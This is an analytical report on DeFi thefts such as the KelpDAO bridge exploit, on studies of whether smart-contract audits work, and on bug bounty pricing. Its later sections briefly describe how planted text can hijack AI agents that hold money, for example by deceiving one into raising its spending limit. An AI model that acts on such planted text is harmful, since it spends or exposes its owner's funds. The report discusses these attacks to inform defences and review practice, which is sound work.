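KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that earns rewards for its owner. Users could move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge built on LayerZero, a system for sending messages between chains. The bridge released tokens on one chain when an outside service, called a verifier, confirmed that a user had locked matching tokens on another. LayerZero lets each application decide how many verifiers it requires. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

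LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March 2026, when attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into running malicious software. They then took control of the servers from which the verifier read blockchain data. On 18 April they disabled an outside data source, leaving the verifier with only corrupted servers. These servers sent it data showing a transfer that had never happened, while LayerZero's monitoring tools continued to receive correct data. The verifier confirmed the transfer, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

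OpenZeppelin emphasizes that none of the smart contracts had a bug. The verifier's signing keys were safe too. The verifier signed a false statement because its sources gave it false information. An AI agent with valid credentials fails in much the same way when it acts on text that an attacker has planted.

The bridge held a large stock of rsETH and would release it on one confirmation. The thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens as collateral at Aave, a DeFi lending protocol, and borrowed $190 million in ether against them. This was about 85% of the tokens' value before the theft, probably much more than the thieves could have got by selling so many at once. Borrowing from Aave therefore raised *k*, the spendable share of the loot in the break-even model. It also spread the damage to Aave, which faced between $123 million and $230 million in loans that nobody would repay, and users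 withdrew $13 billion from DeFi within 48 hours, according to Immunefi.

The missing defence was a second verifier with its own data sources. This option was available and well known, but the two companies disagreed about who should have insisted on it. LayerZero Labs says that KelpDAO had reduced its required verifiers from two to one. According to rekt.news, KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had reviewed its setup in eight conversations over two and a half years without objecting, and that 47% of applications on LayerZero also used a single verifier. LayerZero later conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. The company now refuses to be any application's only required verifier.

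### Did attackers move from code to keys and people?

Many security companies say that thieves have moved from exploiting flaws in code to exploiting stolen keys, deceived employees and weak operating procedures. OpenZeppelin, which sells reviews of such procedures, writes that these failures caused the vast majority of major incidents over the past three years. Beyer's yearly figures appear to support this. Thefts through keys, deceived people, compromised suppliers and captured votes made up 17.3% of losses in 2022, 65.6% in 2023, 74.6% in 2024 and 70.8% in 2025.

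But these figures combine exchanges with DeFi protocols, and two thefts strongly affect them. Counting Ronin as a private-key theft raises the 2022 share from 17.3% to about 39%. Excluding Bybit, which is an exchange, cuts the 2025 share from 70.8% to about a quarter. Thefts from two other exchanges, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, account for half of all losses in 2024. The apparent lasting change in how thieves operate may largely reflect a change in which kind of institution suffered the biggest theft.

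Among DeFi protocols alone, by contrast, the share of losses caused by private-key thefts fell from 28.7% in 2022 and 32.2% in 2023 to 8.1% in 2025, when flaws in protocols' own code caused 89%, according to Immunefi. A few incidents dominate these shares too. The Ronin theft probably accounts for most of the key losses in 2022. The thefts from Balancer and Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain that lost $223 million through an arithmetic error, together account for about half of all DeFi losses in 2025.

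The thefts from KelpDAO and Drift made up roughly 60% of DeFi losses in the first half of 2026, and neither depended on a coding error in the victim's contracts. Drift's attackers posed as a trading firm for about six months, met its staff in person at conferences, and got members of its security council to sign away control without realizing it. But code flaws still caused 125 of the 207 thefts that TRM Labs counted.

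Large thefts of both kinds occurred later in the year. In September, a software bug cost Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, $320 million, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). The DeFi protocol Chainflip lost $12 million even though 100 of its 150 validators had to take part in signing any transaction. Chainflip says it knows how its key leaked but has not explained it publicly, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

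Exchanges hold most customer funds in accounts that their own staff control, so thieves have had little code to exploit. They have always needed the keys or the help, knowing or not, of someone who can use them. But the thefts have grown larger. Immunefi calls 2025 the worst year on record for key thefts from exchanges and similar custodians, and the Binance theft of October 2026 was several times larger than the Bybit theft.

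The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that attackers aim their most laborious attacks on people and operations at the richest targets, whether those are exchanges or DeFi protocols. TRM Labs attributes 66% of the losses in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, whose hackers can spend months on one victim. Investigators also link North Korea to the Bybit, KelpDAO and Drift thefts. An AI agent with a few hundred dollars is unlikely to attract that much effort, but a company that holds the keys for a million such agents might.

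## Studies of whether audits prevent theft

Specialists had audited Balancer's code several times before thieves took more than $100 million from the protocol. One failure is weak evidence about audits in general, because nobody hears about the thefts that audits prevent. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of audited and unaudited protocols, but their results conflict. One comparison found that thieves attacked audited protocols about a quarter as often as unaudited ones, but another found no reliable benefit from audits.

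### What an audit covers

Before an audit, the client and the auditor agree on which parts of the code to review and which fixed version to use. The auditor's conclusions apply only to those parts of that version. Beyer points out that a conventional audit does not cover how signers look after their keys, the websites people use to access the protocol, the systems that build and deploy the software, or code from outside suppliers.

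*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes how audits usually work. Auditors read the code, run automated tools over it, watch how it behaves in a test environment and consider whether users could profit by abusing its rules. They grade each problem by severity and check the developers' fixes before issuing a final report. Auditors need no licence and have no common standard, so two audits of the same code could differ greatly in depth.

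Most protocols that want a review before launch hire a firm for a fixed fee. The firm might assign two to four people for two to four weeks, and it earns the same however many serious bugs they find. A later theft can damage its reputation, but perhaps only briefly. Landsman and colleagues found that after a theft from an audited protocol, the auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, around a fifth of a large firm's average share. They detected no loss after six months or a year.

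In an audit competition, the protocol funds a prize pool and many researchers examine the code at once, usually for three to seven days. Judges then divide the pool by the severity of each person's findings. Code4rena, a platform for these competitions, reported an average of 70 reviewers per competition. Reviewers have a strong incentive to look for the worst bugs but less reason to report minor weaknesses, and no single reviewer is responsible for covering all of the code. Unlike a competition, a bug bounty stays open while the protocol is running.

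### Two comparisons that disagree

Zhou and colleagues studied 776 protocols on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 17 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues concluded that an audit can cut the probability of an attack by a factor of four, but they called this a rough approximation because only 56 of the protocols had been attacked.

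Their data also have a timing problem, because they recorded whether each protocol had been audited in June 2022, after the attacks. A protocol that bought its first audit because of a theft would count as audited, which makes audits look less effective than they are. But protocols that escaped attack had more time to get an audit, while any that collapsed after a theft had no later chance to get one, and this makes audits look more effective. It is unclear which error is larger.

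In the same paper, however, Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that preventive defences reduced the harm to protocols that had suffered an incident (p = 0.21). They measured those defences by whether the protocol had an audit and whether it could pause its contracts. This result is consistent with their main comparison, since an audit could prevent many attacks without limiting the damage from a flaw it missed.

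Landsman and colleagues studied a larger and later sample of 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, using nearly 10,000 audit reports. About 46% of the protocols had an audit before launch, and about 4% suffered a theft within six months of launch. The odds of a theft were about 36% higher for audited protocols, even after adjusting for size, type and other measured features, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

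### How selection can produce both results

Landsman and colleagues don't conclude that audits cause thefts. Developers choose whether to buy an audit, and the reasons for their choice can also affect the risk of theft. This problem, known as selection, can make the same audit look useless or extremely effective.

Suppose there are 1,000 protocols. Without an audit, half of them have a 12% chance of being robbed and the other half a 2% chance. An audit halves the risk for any protocol, and 500 protocols buy one. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on who the buyers are:

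| Who buys the 500 audits | Share of audited protocols robbed | Share of unaudited protocols robbed | Apparent effect of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk protocols | 5% | 4% | Raises the risk by a quarter |
| 100 high-risk and 400 low-risk protocols | 2% | 10% | Cuts the risk by 80% |

Both patterns are plausible in DeFi. Protocols with more money and riskier features have more reason to buy an audit. In Landsman and colleagues' data, 25% of audited protocols used an oracle and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 12% and 16% of unaudited ones. Audited protocols also had average first-day deposits about four times as large, calculated from logarithms to limit the influence of a few very large protocols. Fear of theft also increases demand for audits. After six major thefts, new protocols that used oracles became about five percentage points more likely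 to hire a leading audit firm, relative to other new protocols.

On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues' comparison could have made audits look more effective than they are, because it did not adjust for differences between protocols. A careful team is probably more likely both to pay for an audit and to write safe code, while someone who launches a hasty copy of another protocol may do neither.

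### Attempts to remove selection

One way to reduce the problem is to compare only similar protocols. Landsman and colleagues used each protocol's measured features to estimate how likely it was to be audited, then matched audited protocols with unaudited ones of similar likelihood, which gave 1,425 pairs. The odds of a theft were still about 16% higher with an audit, but the 95% interval runs from 18% lower to 62% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit. It is not compatible with the fourfold reduction that Zhou and colleagues found, unless the pairs still differed in some important way. They may have, because matching cannot balance features the researchers did not measure, such as the developers' skill.

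Another approach uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects thefts only by changing how many protocols get audits. Landsman and colleagues used an August 2022 announcement in which the FBI urged investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had been audited. They expected this to matter most to protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, and the audit rate among those protocols rose by about 11 percentage points relative to others.

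In the simplest version of this method, the researcher divides the change in the theft rate by the change in the audit rate. If the audit rate rises by only 11 percentage points, a chance change of one point in the theft rate looks like an effect of about nine points. The study's estimate of the effect of audits had a standard error four times as large as the estimate itself. It is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect, so this part of the study is not evidence that audits fail.

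#### Leading firms

Landsman and colleagues also asked whether it matters which firm does the audit. They classed a firm as top-tier if it was among the three with the largest market share at the time. The label therefore measures popularity, and it reflects quality only if clients judge quality well. The six firms that the study treats as top-tier do not include Trail of Bits or OpenZeppelin, which both reviewed Balancer's code.

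Landsman and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as their instrument. They argue that teams with a public code repository could use ChatGPT to check their own code, and so had less need for an expensive auditor. These teams' use of top-tier firms fell by about 17 percentage points relative to other teams. Using this change, they estimated that a top-tier audit substantially reduces the chance of a theft.

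This result assumes that ChatGPT affected thefts only through its effect on top-tier audits, which is doubtful. If it also helped developers fix bugs, thefts would have fallen as top-tier audits became rarer, and the estimate would understate the value of those audits. If it helped attackers find flaws in public code, thefts would have risen for a reason unrelated to audits, and the estimate would overstate their value. A second estimate, which used a different instrument based on which blockchains each protocol used, also suggested a benefit, but it covered only 192 protocols.

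The evidence is less clear on whether top-tier audits reduce the size of losses. Landsman and colleagues describe their main estimate as significant, but its standard error (5.145) is almost as large as the estimate (−5.488). Two checks on smaller samples did show significant reductions.

The apparent advantage of top-tier firms disappeared under a third method, the Heckman correction. The researchers modelled which protocols get audits and used the model to adjust for unmeasured traits that audited protocols may share. Among 1,849 audited protocols, those with top-tier auditors then fared no better than the rest. However, the method adjusts for the decision to get any audit, not for the choice of firm. If the riskiest protocols seek out the best-known firms, the corrected comparison could still hide a real benefit. An advantage for top-tier firms is plausible, but the study does not establish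 it.

#### Bug bounties and competitions

Landsman and colleagues compared the same protocols with and without a "decentralized" audit, meaning a bug bounty or an audit competition. They found that the risk of theft was 1.7 percentage points lower with one. Because they grouped bounties and competitions together, their results can't show which of the two helps.

Part of that difference may be due to the protocols' age. Nearly 80% of the thefts in the data happened within six months of launch, and many protocols adopted a bounty only after a theft, so their risk might have fallen anyway as they got older. The researchers adjusted for the calendar year but not directly for a protocol's age. Using the ChatGPT instrument, they also estimated that a bounty lowers the chance of a theft by 28 percentage points. That cannot be the effect on a typical protocol, since only about 4% of protocols suffered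 a theft in their first six months. Bounty programmes may well help, but the study gives no credible estimate of how much.

### What auditors find and what thieves exploit

Beyer compared 23,818 findings in public reports from 22 audit firms with the causes of the 218 thefts in the loss records. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing checks on inputs made up 37.6% of the findings. Of these three, only logic errors were a major cause of theft, and they accounted for 3.8% of losses. The two costliest causes, stolen keys and deception, hardly appeared in the reports because audits don't usually cover them.

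The mismatch for logic errors comes mostly from comparing a number of findings with an amount of money. Logic errors caused 37 of the 218 thefts (17%), close to their 14.6% share of findings, but those thefts were smaller than average. In addition, 60% of findings were graded as low severity or informational, and many code-quality problems could never have led to a theft.

The comparison has a deeper problem, because a serious flaw that an auditor reports and the developers fix appears in the findings but never in the losses. If auditors caught every logic error and developers fixed them all, logic errors would be common in the findings but absent from the losses.

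Beyer also reports that 105 of the 218 victims (48%) had at least one public audit before the theft. We can't tell from this share whether audited protocols were safer without knowing how common audits were among similar protocols that escaped theft. If 46% of all protocols had audits, as in Landsman and colleagues' sample, audited protocols would be about 9% more likely than unaudited ones to become victims. If 73% had audits, as in Zhou and colleagues' sample, they would be about 65% less likely. Neither sample closely matches Beyer's victims, which include exchanges.

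An audit may also not have covered the part that failed. Beyer lists the twelve largest thefts from audited victims and says nine had causes outside the normal scope of an audit. That count appears to wrongly include the $80 million theft from FEI/Rari, which involved reentrancy, a well-known coding flaw in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has updated its records. Excluding that theft still leaves eight of the twelve.

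Smaller thefts give a somewhat different picture. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, in *DeFi Auditing*, read the reports on 43 audited projects that attackers had exploited by April 2022:

| What the audit report contained | Projects |
|---|---|
| No mention of the exploited flaw | 25 |
| A search for that kind of flaw, which missed it | 11 |
| A warning about the flaw | 7 |

Of the seven projects with a warning, three had done nothing, two had fixed the flaw but evidently not well enough, one had partly fixed it, and the outcome for the last was unclear. Auditors often leave out checks that found nothing, so they may have looked for a flaw that their report doesn't mention. Zhou and colleagues examined 30 reports from six firms. Only 19 explicitly mentioned checking for access-control mistakes, although every firm mentioned this in at least one report.

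In Beyer's data, the share of findings rated critical or high-severity fell by about a third, from 22.7% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2023, 16.0% in 2024 and 15.0% in 2025. The paper's abstract incorrectly says the share held steady at 15–17% in every complete year. Code may have become safer, or auditors may have started to report more minor problems. The mix of firms also changed, with 12 publishing reports in 2022 and 17 in 2024.

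Beyer recommends that protocols pay for reviews of their keys, staff procedures and suppliers alongside code audits. The loss records support this advice, but following it would also bring more business to companies that sell security reviews, such as Beyer's employer.

### Immunefi's comparison of firms and competitions

Immunefi, which runs audit competitions and bug bounties, compared 58 of its own competitions with 1,178 audits by leading firms. It announced the results in August, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). The competitions found an average of 6.2 critical or high-severity bugs each, while the audits averaged 1.5 and the median audit found none. Immunefi put the cost of finding one critical bug at $6,548 in a competition and about $66,000 in a private audit.

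Immunefi has an obvious interest in this result. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the number of bugs reviewers find depends on how many the code contains. If protocols send longer or less polished code to competitions, the competitions will find more bugs even if their reviewers are no better. A median of zero could mean that the firms missed a lot, or that their clients' code was already good. It also means that at least half of the audits found nothing serious, so the audits that did find something must have averaged at least three serious bugs.

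Results vary among competitions too. Code4rena reported just over 950 high-severity bugs from about 280 competitions, or roughly 3.4 each, though its grading may differ from Immunefi's. A fairer comparison of firms and competitions would give both the same code and count the bugs each missed.

### Reviewing systems that change

An audit can become out of date as soon as developers change the code. Zhou and colleagues labelled victims "partially audited" if the audit had covered an older version or different contracts. Beyer similarly attributes the thefts from the lending protocol Euler and the bridges Nomad and Qubit to vulnerable code that was newer than the audit, outside its scope or not fully examined. The problem may be growing, because more developers now build contracts whose code they can replace after launch. Findings about upgrades and initial set-up rose from about 4% of the total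 in 2022 to about 11% in 2025.

AI agents can change much more often. The company that supplies the model may update it, the owner may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect a new tool, and an agent with long-term memory changes as it works. If each change had a 2% chance of introducing a serious weakness, an agent that changed once a week would have about a 65% chance of acquiring at least one within a year. A single review before launch would be poor protection against weaknesses introduced later.

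A useful review of an agent would therefore record the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions tested, and the owner would repeat the tests whenever any of these changed. Even then, the results would be less certain than for a smart contract, because the agent may respond differently to the same text on another day.

An agent's spending limits are easier to review. If a smart contract or a wallet provider enforces a daily limit, auditors can examine that code in the usual way, and their conclusions will still hold after the model changes. They would need to check that the agent cannot raise the limit, since otherwise an attacker could deceive the agent into raising it.

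## Bug bounties: models, prices and payouts

A bug bounty can prevent theft in two ways. It can persuade someone who has found a flaw to report it instead of using it, which requires a reward that can compete with the proceeds of theft. It can also lead honest researchers to search harder and find the flaw before a thief does. Much smaller rewards can have this second effect, and most of the evidence is about it.

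### The finder's choice

Suppose someone has already found a flaw and has no moral objection to stealing. Reporting it is the better choice if

*B* + *R* ≥ *pkV* − *qF*

*B* is the bounty and *R* is the monetary value of the reputation the finder gains from the report. The right-hand side is the thief's expected profit in the break-even model without the cost *c*, because the finder has already done the search and we assume that carrying out the attack takes about as much work as writing the report.

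In an example with invented numbers, $100,000 is at risk, an attack has a 90% chance of success and the thief can cash out 60% of what they steal. Theft brings in $54,000 on average, or $44,000 after subtracting an expected punishment of $10,000. A $10,000 bounty is worth $34,000 less than that, so the finder would report the flaw only if the boost to their reputation were worth at least the difference.

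The finder may also doubt that the bounty will be paid. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a problem of fair exchange, since the buyer wants to see the flaw before paying and the finder wants to be paid before revealing it. A finder who sees a 50% chance of payment should value a $10,000 bounty at $5,000.

Breidenbach and colleagues propose a way to make a small bounty more effective. Developers write several independent versions of a smart contract and run them side by side. If the versions disagree, the contract stops and automatically pays whoever exposed the disagreement. A flaw in one version is enough to earn the bounty, but a thief needs the same flaw in all of them, so *p* falls while *B* stays the same. In an older NASA experiment, three versions of a program failed together at least 75 times less often than a single version did. If the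 same ratio applied to theft, the $54,000 in the example would shrink to $720, and a $1,000 bounty would be enough. But the experiment measured ordinary failures, and a thief who deliberately searches for a shared flaw might succeed more often.

### What the 10% custom assumes

The usual bounty for reporting a critical flaw in DeFi is 10% of the funds at risk, up to a maximum. Immunefi's *A DeFi Security Standard* proposed this in early 2021 as an experiment whose percentage would go up or down depending on the results. It argued that even criminals would prefer the bounty, because they lose much of what they steal to laundering, freezes and poor sale prices, and have to worry about prison and revenge. A bounty is legal money, and a reputation for finding serious flaws can lead to job offers.

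These are sensible reasons for a discount, but Immunefi did not estimate its size. With the numbers in the example above, a 10% bounty pays more than theft only when less than about $23,000 is at risk. At $10 million, the bounty is $1 million and the expected proceeds of theft are $5.4 million, so the finder would have to value avoiding punishment and their reputation at $4.4 million in total. Someone who ignored both would accept 10% only if *p* × *k* were at most 10%.

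The custom therefore makes sense only if large thefts are much harder to profit from than small ones. This is plausible up to a point, since a big theft attracts more investigators and a thief can't sell a huge amount of an obscure token at the market price. But the KelpDAO thieves borrowed about 85% of the value of the tokens they used as collateral. Hackers who work for a government and don't fear arrest are even less likely to settle for 10%.

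Paying a percentage of the funds at risk also gives the finder a reason to wait. If deposits are likely to grow from $200,000 to $2 million, a 10% bounty is worth $20,000 today and $200,000 later. Many programmes therefore set a minimum. To earn Immunefi's quality badge, a programme with scaled rewards must pay at least 10% of funds at risk for a critical flaw, subject to its maximum, and must never pay less than $50,000 or a quarter of that maximum, whichever is lower. A minimum reduces the gain from waiting but doesn't remove it. A finder who waits also risks someone else reporting the flaw first.

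### A race between white hats and thieves

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the second way a bounty can work. In the model, white hats and thieves search for the same severe flaws. White hats always report the flaws they find and thieves always use them to steal, so nobody chooses between reporting and stealing.

The software's vendor moves first, by choosing a release date and a bounty. White hats and thieves then decide how hard to search. Only the first to find a flaw gains anything from it, so a higher bounty makes white hats search harder and leaves fewer flaws for thieves. The vendor wants to minimize the combined cost of thefts and bounties, and for a given release date its best bounty is

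*B* = ½ × (*L* + (*h*/*t*) × *W* − *R*) − *h* × *N* × (*N* − 1) / (2 × *m* × *K*)

*L* is the vendor's loss from a theft, and *W* is what a thief expects to make from being first, roughly *pkV* in the earlier notation. The parameters *h* and *t* measure how costly searching is for white hats and thieves, respectively. Of the *N* expert searchers, *m* are thieves. *K* is the chance that the software still contains a severe flaw at release.

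The best bounty rises with the vendor's loss, the thief's gain and the chance of a remaining flaw. If both groups have the same search costs, each extra dollar that a thief expects to make raises the best bounty by 50 cents. Each extra dollar's worth of reputation lowers it by 50 cents, so a vendor can replace some of the cash with public credit. The last term is there because one person's extra effort matters less when many people are searching, so a bounty buys less protection. AI tools that lower search costs for thieves (*t*) but not for white hats (*h*) would raise the best bounty.

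A bounty in this model can be useful even when it is far smaller than the proceeds of theft, because it only has to motivate people who would never steal. Gal-Or and colleagues also find that the programme increases the vendor's profit whenever a positive bounty is optimal and both groups have some chance of winning. They treat bounties as an addition to testing before release, not a replacement for it.

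The benefit depends on white hats finding flaws that thieves would otherwise have found. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites RAND Corporation research on how often two groups find the same flaw, which put the overlap at under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years. If thieves and white hats rarely find the same flaws during a protocol's life, bounties prevent fewer thefts than the model implies. The overlap may be greater in DeFi, where both groups can read the same short public programs, but RAND's figures do not show whether it is.

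### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google provides the best evidence on whether higher rewards bring in better reports. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using data on 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 researchers.

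They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the average reward doubles the number of reported flaws.

| Type of flaw | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Flaws in the most sensitive systems | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
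| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Flaws rated high or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

Reports of all kinds rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month, while the average reward rose by 177%. The response was much stronger for the most sensitive systems, but the numbers are small. The study's figures imply about six flaws in these systems in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. The increase is large, but 7.24 is a very imprecise estimate of its size.

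Google rates how sensitive a system is separately from how bad the flaw is. The number of severe flaws found rose by only 55%, while the average reward for them more than tripled. Higher pay seems to have changed where researchers looked more than it increased the total number of severe flaws they found.

The number of new researchers who joined each month hardly changed, but existing researchers turned to the most sensitive systems, and a small group of unusually productive newcomers arrived. Some of these newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at the expense of those programmes.

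Two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant change, so a general trend is a less likely explanation for the results. Wang and colleagues still advise caution about cause and effect, because other events in those months could have affected what researchers did. The study also has no data on thieves, so it cannot show whether anyone reported a flaw they would otherwise have exploited.

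### What DeFi programmes pay

Immunefi reports that programmes on its platform paid $107.3 million for critical flaws between January 2021 and February 2026. The median payout was $20,000 and the mean was $114,355. A few very large awards raise the mean, including one of $10 million that accounts for 9% of the total. The median is well under the $50,000 minimum in Immunefi's own standard, so many programmes must have had low maximums or terms outside that standard.

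Immunefi compares the $20,000 median payout with an average theft of about $25 million. This exaggerates the case for bounties because it compares a median with a mean and assumes that a thief would have exploited every reported flaw. A fairer calculation uses the mean payout and the median theft of $2.2 million in 2024 and 2025. On those figures, rewards for critical flaws pay for themselves if at least 5% of the flaws would otherwise have led to a median-sized theft. That threshold is fairly low, but the calculation leaves out platform fees, rewards for minor flaws and the cost of checking reports.

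Immunefi's platform paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid flaws in the first half of 2026, or about $16,000 each, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Thieves took 72 times that total in the same period. But bounties for coding errors could not have prevented the two largest of those thefts, from KelpDAO and Drift.

Immunefi also estimates that researchers have reported about 1,238 critical flaws through bounty platforms, while thieves have exploited about 320. It attributes only 79 of the reported flaws to its rival HackenProof. HackenProof's chief executive, Matviiv, disputes this in *1,100+ Valid Critical Vulnerabilities Later*, which puts the platform's total at over 1,100, including 509 in blockchain products. Using 509 instead of 79 would raise the ratio of reported to exploited flaws from about four to one to about five to one, and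 cut Immunefi's share of the reports from 92% to 69%. Neither ratio shows how many thefts bounties prevented, because nobody knows how many of the reported flaws thieves would have found.

### Prices compared with funds at risk

The highest advertised rewards are in the millions. Fortune (2024) reported that the decentralized exchange Uniswap offered up to $15.5 million for flaws in its new version, to beat the $15 million that LayerZero had offered in 2023. Most maximums are far lower. One programme on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds affected, up to $1 million. Under that cap, a person who reports a flaw that endangers $10 million gets the full 10%, but a person who reports one that endangers $1 billion gets only 0.1%. Caps therefore most weaken the incentive to report the flaws that would be most profitable to exploit.

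Few protocols can spare 10% of their users' deposits, which is a practical reason to cap rewards. Immunefi suggests paying in newly issued tokens, paying over time, or asking users to approve in advance a reward taken from their deposits. Immunefi's own programme caps the reward for a smart-contract flaw at $50,000.

Three well-documented cases all fall far below 10%:

| Protocol | Reported funds at risk | Reward | Share of funds at risk |
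|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole | $736 million | $10 million paid | 1.4% |
| Injective | $500 million | $50,000 offered | 0.01% |
| DxSale | at least $5.2 million | $500 offered | at most 0.01% |

The Wormhole bridge started its bounty programme in February 2022, shortly after a thief took about $323 million from it, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* (2022). Later that month, a researcher known as satya0x reported a flaw in its main Ethereum contract, which held $736 million. Wormhole fixed the flaw the same day and paid its maximum reward of $10 million. Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* explains that the flaw could have locked users' funds. Nobody can spend locked funds, so *k* was probably low, and the reward may have been generous compared with what a thief could have made.

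Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure* reports a researcher's claim that a flaw let any user drain any account on the Injective blockchain. The researcher says Injective fixed the flaw, went silent for three months, and then offered $50,000, which it had not paid. Injective had not responded to Protos when the article appeared. Its advertised terms promised 10% of affected funds up to $500,000, so any flaw that endangered more than $5 million could have earned the maximum, though the terms also considered the funds at risk relative to the blockchain's market value. Most of the $500 million reportedly at risk was in Injective's own token, whose price would probably have collapsed if a thief had tried to sell it, so that figure overstates what a thief could have kept.

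DL News reported that DxSale, which helps projects launch new tokens, offered the security company Decurity $500. Decurity's chief executive said that thanks without any money would have been better.

Once a protocol learns about a flaw, it has little financial reason to pay well for the report, apart from protecting its reputation among researchers. But refusing to pay affects other protocols, because finders who hear about the refusal will expect less from the next bounty. Platforms try to limit this problem with contracts. To qualify for Immunefi's badge, a project must sign terms that make its bounty programme binding and publish how much it has paid and how quickly it resolves reports.

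### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that reviewers could once take good writing as a sign of careful work. Now they often have to test the claim itself. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, said its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. The Ethereum Foundation, which offers up to $1 million for a critical flaw, warns researchers that AI submissions have slowed its replies.

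Platforms have responded by making it harder to submit reports. Oyama and colleagues report that Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward, Code4rena sets limits based on each person's track record, and Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. Injective's current programme on Cantina requires a $50 deposit and has received 804 reports.

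A small deposit can deter spam without discouraging skilled researchers much. Suppose that one in 500 AI-written reports is right and earns $20,000. Each report then earns $40 on average, so sending thousands is profitable if they cost nothing to write. A $50 deposit, lost on each wrong report, would make this unprofitable. A researcher with a 20% chance of being right would earn $4,000 on average and would hardly notice the deposit.

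Requiring a working demonstration can be a bigger obstacle. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys it had found, but the reviewers asked for proof that would have required an actual attack, then closed the reports without payment.

Oyama and colleagues add these obstacles to Gal-Or and colleagues' model to test whether the obstacles help the vendor. They burden white hats but not thieves, who never use the platform. Some white hats leave and thieves win more races, but the vendor has fewer reports to check. In the main example, the number of expert white hats falls from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs nothing, the vendor's total costs rise by 9%. If checking is about twice as burdensome as at the break-even point, they fall by 6%.

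The break-even level rises with the cost of a theft, so strict rules are most likely to hurt the vendors that would lose the most from one. The rules can also look successful when they are not, because each remaining white hat wins more often. These results hold for a vendor that leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty gains nothing from the rules, since it can reduce the number of reports by paying less.

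The model is probably too pessimistic about the rules. It contains no spam, so it counts the harm from driving away good researchers but not the benefit of driving away people who send worthless reports. Its more useful lesson is that a rule should deter bad reports without deterring good ones. Paying more for reports that are easy to check could also help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* expects programmes to pay more for reports that include a reliable way to reproduce the flaw, a proposed fix and tests for it.

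### Bounties for hijacked agents

Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all started AI-related bounty programmes in recent years. Some have aims other than preventing theft. Anthropic's 2025 programme, for example, tests the company's safety defences. Coinbase, which provides wallets for agents, has a programme on the platform HackerOne. Immunefi counted three critical reports there, all about business logic rather than smart contracts, but did not say whether any involved agents. It is still unclear whether any of these companies pays more for a hijacked agent when the agent controls more money.

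DeFi's method of pricing bounties by the funds at risk would be easy to apply to only some agent flaws. CertiK's *Reward by Threat Level* uses this method for flaws in smart contracts, because anyone can measure the funds at risk on the blockchain. It uses flat rates for flaws in the blockchain network itself, where nobody can measure those funds reliably. A flaw in a contract that enforces an agent's spending limit could be priced like other smart contract flaws. Text that deceives the underlying model is more like a network flaw, because nobody knows how many agents it would work on or how much money they hold.

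Agents' owners are also badly placed to pay bounties. Suppose that 10,000 people each have an agent with $200, and one text can deceive all of the agents. A bounty of a tenth of the total would be $200,000, but a tenth of one owner's balance is only $20, which would not cover the cost of checking a report. The model's developer or the wallet provider could pay for everyone. But in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, the best bounty depends partly on the vendor's own loss, and it is unsettled who has to bear the loss when someone deceives an agent. A developer that expects users to bear it has less reason to offer a large bounty.

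Reports about agents will also be harder to check. If an attack works 20% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has about a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might reject a valid report. Researchers would need test accounts with no real money, and programmes would have to say in advance how often an attack must succeed to count.

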